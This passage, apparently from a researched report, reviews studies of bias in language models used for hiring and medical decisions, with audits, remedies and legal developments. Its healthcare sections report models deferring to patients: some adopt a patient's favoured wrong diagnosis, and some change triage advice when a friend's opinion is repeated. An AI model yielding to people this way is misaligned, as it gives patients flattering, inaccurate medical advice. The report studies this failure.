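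The design also made it easy to follow the AI. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. Most participants were not experienced recruiters. An expert with more time might do better, especially if the AI recommended someone clearly weaker. But hiring often involves close calls between good candidates, where a small bias can decide the outcome.

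Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. Taking the test seemed to make them select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

### Which remedies work

Instructing a model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy for group bias but the least reliable. All of Karvonen and Marks's prompts included such an instruction, and the bias still returned when the prompts also contained realistic details.

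Removing names from CVs doesn't reliably hide a candidate's background from a language model. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 CVs with no names and the same declared language, but different community activities and interests. On average, the models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the signs were explicit, and between 9% and 69% of the time when they were subtle. Yet being able to identify a background didn't mean the models used it to score the CVs. The common difference in scores between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

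Under other conditions, models do seem to use such clues. Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network. With the Meta description in the prompt, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Removing names can also change scores for everyone. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored the same CV lower with a name than without one, while others scored it higher. An employer that hides names therefore needs to reset its pass mark.

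The most effective remedy for group bias changes the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts about Black and white people, and found the direction in which they differed. They then moved every CV to the midpoint along that direction:

new activations = v − (v · u − b)u

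Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (with length 1), v · u is the CV's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the average position is 2 for one group and 4 for the other, every CV moves to position 3. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer of the model.

This usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5, even when the only clue was a college. Most models lost little general ability. On a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. But an employer can do this only with a model whose internal workings it can change, which rules out most commercial services. The method also requires someone to choose which characteristics to neutralise, so it wouldn't remove an unsuspected preference, such as one for model-written CVs.

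### Simulated recruiters and applicants

If an employer will use the same model with the same prompt, the model's answers in an audit are direct evidence of how it will treat applicants, whether or not it resembles a person. The answers count as a simulation only when someone uses them to draw conclusions about human recruiters.

Gao and colleagues' results show how badly a simulated recruiter could mislead a researcher, depending on the model. With GPT-3.5, the researcher would have found the same racial gap as the 2022 experiment with real employers. With GPT-5.4 mini, the researcher would have found no discrimination, and with Llama 3.1 8B, discrimination in the opposite direction. A persona prompt doesn't solve the problem. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, changing the role from regular recruiter to senior expert widened the gender gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

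Simulated applicants are even harder to interpret. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in advertisements from 1 to 10. When the wording subtly suggested that some people were unwelcome, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, at 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Such ratings could help an employer find wording to test, but they aren't evidence of how Black applicants would react, because the models may have reproduced a stereotype of what those applicants dislike.

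### The law in December 2026

The main American case is Mobley v. Workday. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026, a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The claims under California law can proceed because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

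More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features itself, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

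None of the audits described here tested Workday's software. If its customers do use different settings, an audit of one configuration would also be weak evidence about the others.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which brings duties to assess and monitor them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act also relies on human oversight, which Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests is a weak safeguard by itself. Two of the researchers, Wilson and Caliskan, argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025) that regulators should also assess how a system affects the judgement of the people who use it.

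## Language models in healthcare decisions

Hiring audits mostly compare how a model treats equally qualified people, because nobody can know for certain who would have done the job best. Many medical cases have a known correct diagnosis, so researchers can also measure how much a bias reduces a model's accuracy. They have tested models that act as clinicians and others that advise patients directly. They have also used models to play patients, so that developers can test a medical chatbot without recruiting people.

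### One operation, two descriptions

Suppose 100 people with lung cancer have the same operation and 90 are alive a month later. A description of the operation can give a survival rate of 90% or a mortality rate of 10%. Both figures state the same fact, so a clinician who recommends surgery after reading one should also recommend it after reading the other.

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, had GPT-4 play 500 different clinicians and asked each whether to recommend surgery, once with survival figures and once with mortality figures. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that 75% recommended surgery when given survival figures and 12% when given mortality figures, so at least 63% changed their advice with the wording. Earlier studies had found a gap of 34 points among real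 physicians. GPT-4 may have been imitating doctors' biases, since the prompts told it to play clinicians, but if so, it exaggerated them. Whatever the cause, a patient would get unreliable advice.

Anchoring and confirmation bias affect how a clinician combines several pieces of evidence. The correct method multiplies the odds of a disease by a number for each new finding:

new odds = old odds × (how common the finding is with the disease / how common it is without)

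Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a blood clot in the lung, or odds of 1 to 4. A test result that is five times as common in people without a clot should cut the odds to 1 to 20, a chance of about 5%. A clinician anchored on the first impression might treat the result as only twice as common without a clot and arrive at 1 to 8, or 11%. Confirmation bias would add to the error by making the clinician look mainly for evidence of a clot. The patient might then get a blood-thinning drug they don't need, which carries a risk of bleeding.

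The order of the findings shouldn't matter either, because the same facts lead to the same odds. But GPT-4 listed a clot as a possible diagnosis every time when Wang and Redelmeier's description of a patient began with coughing up blood, and only 26% of the time when the description began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease.

GPT-4 also judged a treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient had done badly, and in none when the patient had done well. It accounted for how common a disease is much better than doctors usually do. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and some of its other biases ran in the opposite direction from people's. Both models are now several generations old.

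### Misleading hints in exam questions

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, added one misleading sentence to each of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They tested seven kinds of sentence on six models. GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average with the added sentences. It fell by 14 points when the sentence suggested that most of GPT-4's colleagues believed a particular wrong answer, but hardly at all when the sentence said that GPT-4 had been confident of that answer. Llama 2 70B lost about 20 points on average.

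A short warning about the bias raised accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 points in five of the six models. Showing GPT-4 one biased and one correct answer raised its average to 75.2%, higher than its score on the original questions, so the examples probably helped it with the exam in general as well as with the bias.

The added sentences always pointed to a wrong answer, whereas real colleagues are often right. A model that scores 73% alone would do better by following colleagues who are right 80% of the time, so some of the behavior scored as bias in this test could be sensible in a clinic.

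*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) gave ChatGPT diagnostic cases from earlier experiments on doctors. Distracting details in a case misled both trainee doctors and the model. For example, one patient with stomach cancer took painkillers that can cause ulcers and had a father with an ulcer, which led some doctors to diagnose an ulcer. Such details, together with descriptions of rude or distrustful patients, lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points for the doctors and 21 for GPT-4.

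Working on a similar-looking case beforehand lowered the doctors' accuracy by 15 points but did not affect ChatGPT's, even when Schmidt and colleagues told it to keep the earlier cases in mind. That comparison used only about a dozen cases. But in the exam test, a sentence about a recent similar patient lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 67.9%, perhaps because the sentence named one of the answer options.

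### Tests of newer models

Language models now make too few mistakes on ordinary exam questions for those questions to measure bias well. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 193 questions from a British exam for physicians, three times each in its fast mode and its reasoning mode. It answered 94.8% correctly in fast mode and 97.2% in reasoning mode. The 46 wrong answers across both modes were too few to tell which kinds of error reasoning prevents.

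Misleading hints still cause many errors. In a 2026 study, Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues gave ten models, five of them reasoning models, 400 questions in the style of a radiology exam, half with images. The Radiological Society of North America gives the average scores in *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*.

| Hint added to the question | Correct, text only | Correct, text and image |
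|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A striking but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| A suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A confident statement in the style of an expert | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored below that on the image questions, which means the hints were steering them towards wrong answers. Reasoning models did better overall, and the other models lost the most accuracy on the image questions. Telling the models to look for misleading cues recovered 5.6 points on the text questions and 15.8 on the image questions. Showing them one example of the mistake recovered 4.0 and 24.9 points. Neither method fully restored accuracy.

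Real cases unfold over time, unlike exam questions, which present everything at once. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models worked through cases in several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly inferred from one patient's drugs that the patient's immune system was weak, but assumed HIV was the cause. It then fixed on an HIV-associated cancer and missed the likelier diagnosis, a lymphoma that had returned. Reviewers picked out only five examples of anchoring, from three models, so these cases illustrate the error but don't show how common it is. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports the same problem in triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, when evidence arrives in stages.

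Experts are not always a better standard. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with psychologists and psychiatrists on disability assessments for people with neurodevelopmental disorders, and found that the models and the experts both made inconsistent decisions.

### When the patient's social group changes the advice

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social group but not the medical facts, and collected 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups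 about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They were also more likely to recommend advanced scans for patients with high incomes.

Extra care can harm patients, because an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks and a mental health assessment can delay the right test for a physical illness. Social facts can matter to treatment, for example when a homeless patient has nowhere to recover, but neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences that Omar's team found.

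The team later tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found it no better than GPT-4o in this respect and seemingly worse on several measures (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). The pattern also varies between models and tasks. Qwen, one of three Chinese models tested in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

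A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, found no significant effect of race or sex. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service underestimated urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. But the results are compatible with a range from an 8-percentage-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-percentage-point disadvantage, so the service could still treat Black and white patients differently.

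### Patients who have already chosen a diagnosis

Many patients arrive with a diagnosis in mind. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tests how this affects models, using 1,273 exam cases turned into conversations. GPT-4o mini played the patient, and each of six models played the doctor for three rounds, then chose one of four answers.

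In the neutral version, the patient described the case fully and fairly. In the biased version, the patient favoured a plausible but wrong diagnosis, emphasised whatever supported it and played down the rest, but still mentioned it. Zuo and colleagues then tried three prompts to counter the bias. The most consistent was an instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects. They also had a reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and choose the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

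| Model that talked to the patient | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Biased patient, best prompt | Neutral patient, o1-mini decides | Biased patient, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
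| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points when the patient favored a wrong diagnosis. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong, it chose the patient's diagnosis 81% of the time, so it agreed with the patient in about 61% of all consultations, compared with about 16% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zuo and colleagues compare the share of errors that matched the patient's view with the one-third expected by chance. That benchmark is too low because they deliberately chose the most tempting wrong answer as the patient's view, and a model would often choose that answer even with a neutral patient.

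The best prompt recovered about half of the loss for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only an eighth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Telling the models to separate facts from the patient's opinions made four of the six less accurate. Lowering the temperature didn't help, and it made the weakest models worse, as one would expect if the patient's story had already made the wrong answer the most likely one.

Zuo and colleagues report that having o1-mini make the decision recovered at least 89% of the lost accuracy for five of the six models. Across those five models, accuracy with a neutral patient also rose, by about half as much on average, so roughly half of the gain probably came from o1-mini being better at the exam. Accuracy was still between 5.5 and 14.8 points lower with a biased patient than with a neutral one. With GPT-4o as the interviewer, this gap grew from 8.5 points to 12.4 when o1-mini made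 the decision. But when o1-mini conducted the whole consultation, the gap was only 2.1 points. A patient's opinion therefore seems to reduce a reasoning model's accuracy much less if the model also asks the questions.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The simulated patient also held its view more firmly than most real patients would, so the 39-point figure is a stress-test result, not an estimate for ordinary consultations.

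### When a friend says it is nothing serious

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a milder kind of pressure on ChatGPT Health. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways. In half the versions, the patient repeated someone else's opinion, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. The service then assigned each version one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

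The remarks had no significant effect when only one level of care was medically right. In borderline cases, where doctors considered two levels acceptable, the remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The published odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same case, so it doesn't mean that changes became twelve times as common. Some remarks raised a false alarm instead of reassuring the patient, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the advice stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable.

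The same study attracted more attention for another result, that ChatGPT Health failed to send 52% of emergencies to the emergency department. This figure comes from four descriptions of only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of those four descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original prompt, which required a one-letter answer. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own style and let the models reply freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with one letter.

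Many of the free-form replies told the patient to seek care that day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood test result was bad or unavailable. The scoring system had no category for conditional advice, so it scored these replies as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked a sample of the replies considered most of them safe. This does not show that the models are safe in general, but a single failure rate from one answer format is weak evidence about their safety.

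Models also differ in how easily they change their advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested all 16 versions of both the asthma and diabetes emergencies, including those with another person's opinion. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 diabetes versions, and its advice varied most when the patient repeated someone else's view.

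### Simulated patients and real ones

Simulated patients such as those in Zuo's study are cheap enough that a developer can run thousands of them before releasing a medical chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether simulated patients predict how well real people will do with a chatbot.

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were considering. Some talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. The researchers then ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the participant.

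| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition. A developer who looked only at the simulated patients would have expected much better results.

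People lost information at two points. First, they didn't tell the chatbot everything it needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important details. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but nearly always did when given the full scenario.

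People then often failed to pick the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

A simple calculation shows how a good model can fail in this way:

success = P(person gives the facts) × P(model is right) × P(person accepts the right answer)

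In a hypothetical example, people report every symptom 70% of the time, the model then gives the right answer 95% of the time, and people accept that answer 50% of the time. Overall, they succeed 33% of the time, and a perfect model would raise this only to 35%. But a simulated patient that reports every symptom and always accepts the right answer would succeed 95% of the time, so testing with it measures little more than the model's medical knowledge.

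GPT-4o's simulated patients named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone. The prompt called for everyday language and no medical knowledge, but a model that has such knowledge may still mention the symptoms that matter. The simulated patients also varied far too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

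This under-dispersion can hide dangerous cases. Two real participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A set of nearly identical simulated patients could easily leave out the wording that led to the second answer.

The simulation also didn't show which scenarios people found difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing the level of care, people scored only about 2 or 3 points higher, and that link was uncertain. Simulated patients' scores on naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores. The simulation would therefore have given a developer little help in deciding which problems to fix.

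The chatbots in this study date from 2024, and the participants were imagining an illness, not worrying about their own. Newer chatbots may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss of information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of the free replies from their newer models included at least one question for the patient. But newer models could also get better at describing symptoms as simulated patients while real people do not, so the gap between the two could grow.

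Other evidence suggests that the design of the conversation matters as much as medical knowledge. In a randomised trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people who used Ada, a dedicated symptom checker, improved their choice of care from 53.2% correct to 64.5%. People who used ChatGPT stayed at about 54%, and their correct answers fell from 16.3% to 8.1% on cases where they could safely stay at home.

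### Doctors who rely on a model

A doctor can catch a model's mistakes but may also adopt them. In an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, described by McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians diagnosed patients with severe breathing problems. Their accuracy rose when they saw ordinary AI predictions and fell when the predictions were systematically biased.

Doctors can also ignore good advice. NEJM Clinician describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, some with access to GPT-4. Access to the model didn't improve their diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians. Telling doctors to trust a model less would therefore keep them from following bad advice, but it would also lead them to ignore more good advice.

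More specific advice may work better. Zwaan (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Large Language Models*, recommends that clinicians try to refute a model's suggestion instead of looking for evidence that confirms it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias.

The best evidence that harm is not inevitable comes from a trial at two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that ran on a small version of GPT-4. PreA asked patients about their symptoms before they saw a specialist, then gave the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it.

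Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. After subtracting the extra time doctors spent reading the reports, PreA saved about 1.1 minutes per patient. Patients also found it easier to communicate with their doctor.

Tao and colleagues checked whether the doctors had copied the chatbot's opinions. If they had, their notes should have looked different from notes on patients who hadn't used PreA. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did no better than chance, and the sets didn't differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnoses, tests and treatment plans.

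This is reassuring, but it can't rule out harm in a few cases, which would hardly change the notes as a whole. When doctors recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's more than 90% of the time. This could be because PreA was usually right or because doctors sometimes followed it. Of the 72 doctors who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 valued its suggested diagnoses, so those suggestions probably had at least some influence.

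None of the trial's main outcomes measured whether the diagnoses were correct. But a specialist examined every patient after reading the chatbot's report, and so had a chance to correct its mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot at home whether to go to hospital may have nobody to correct its mistakes.
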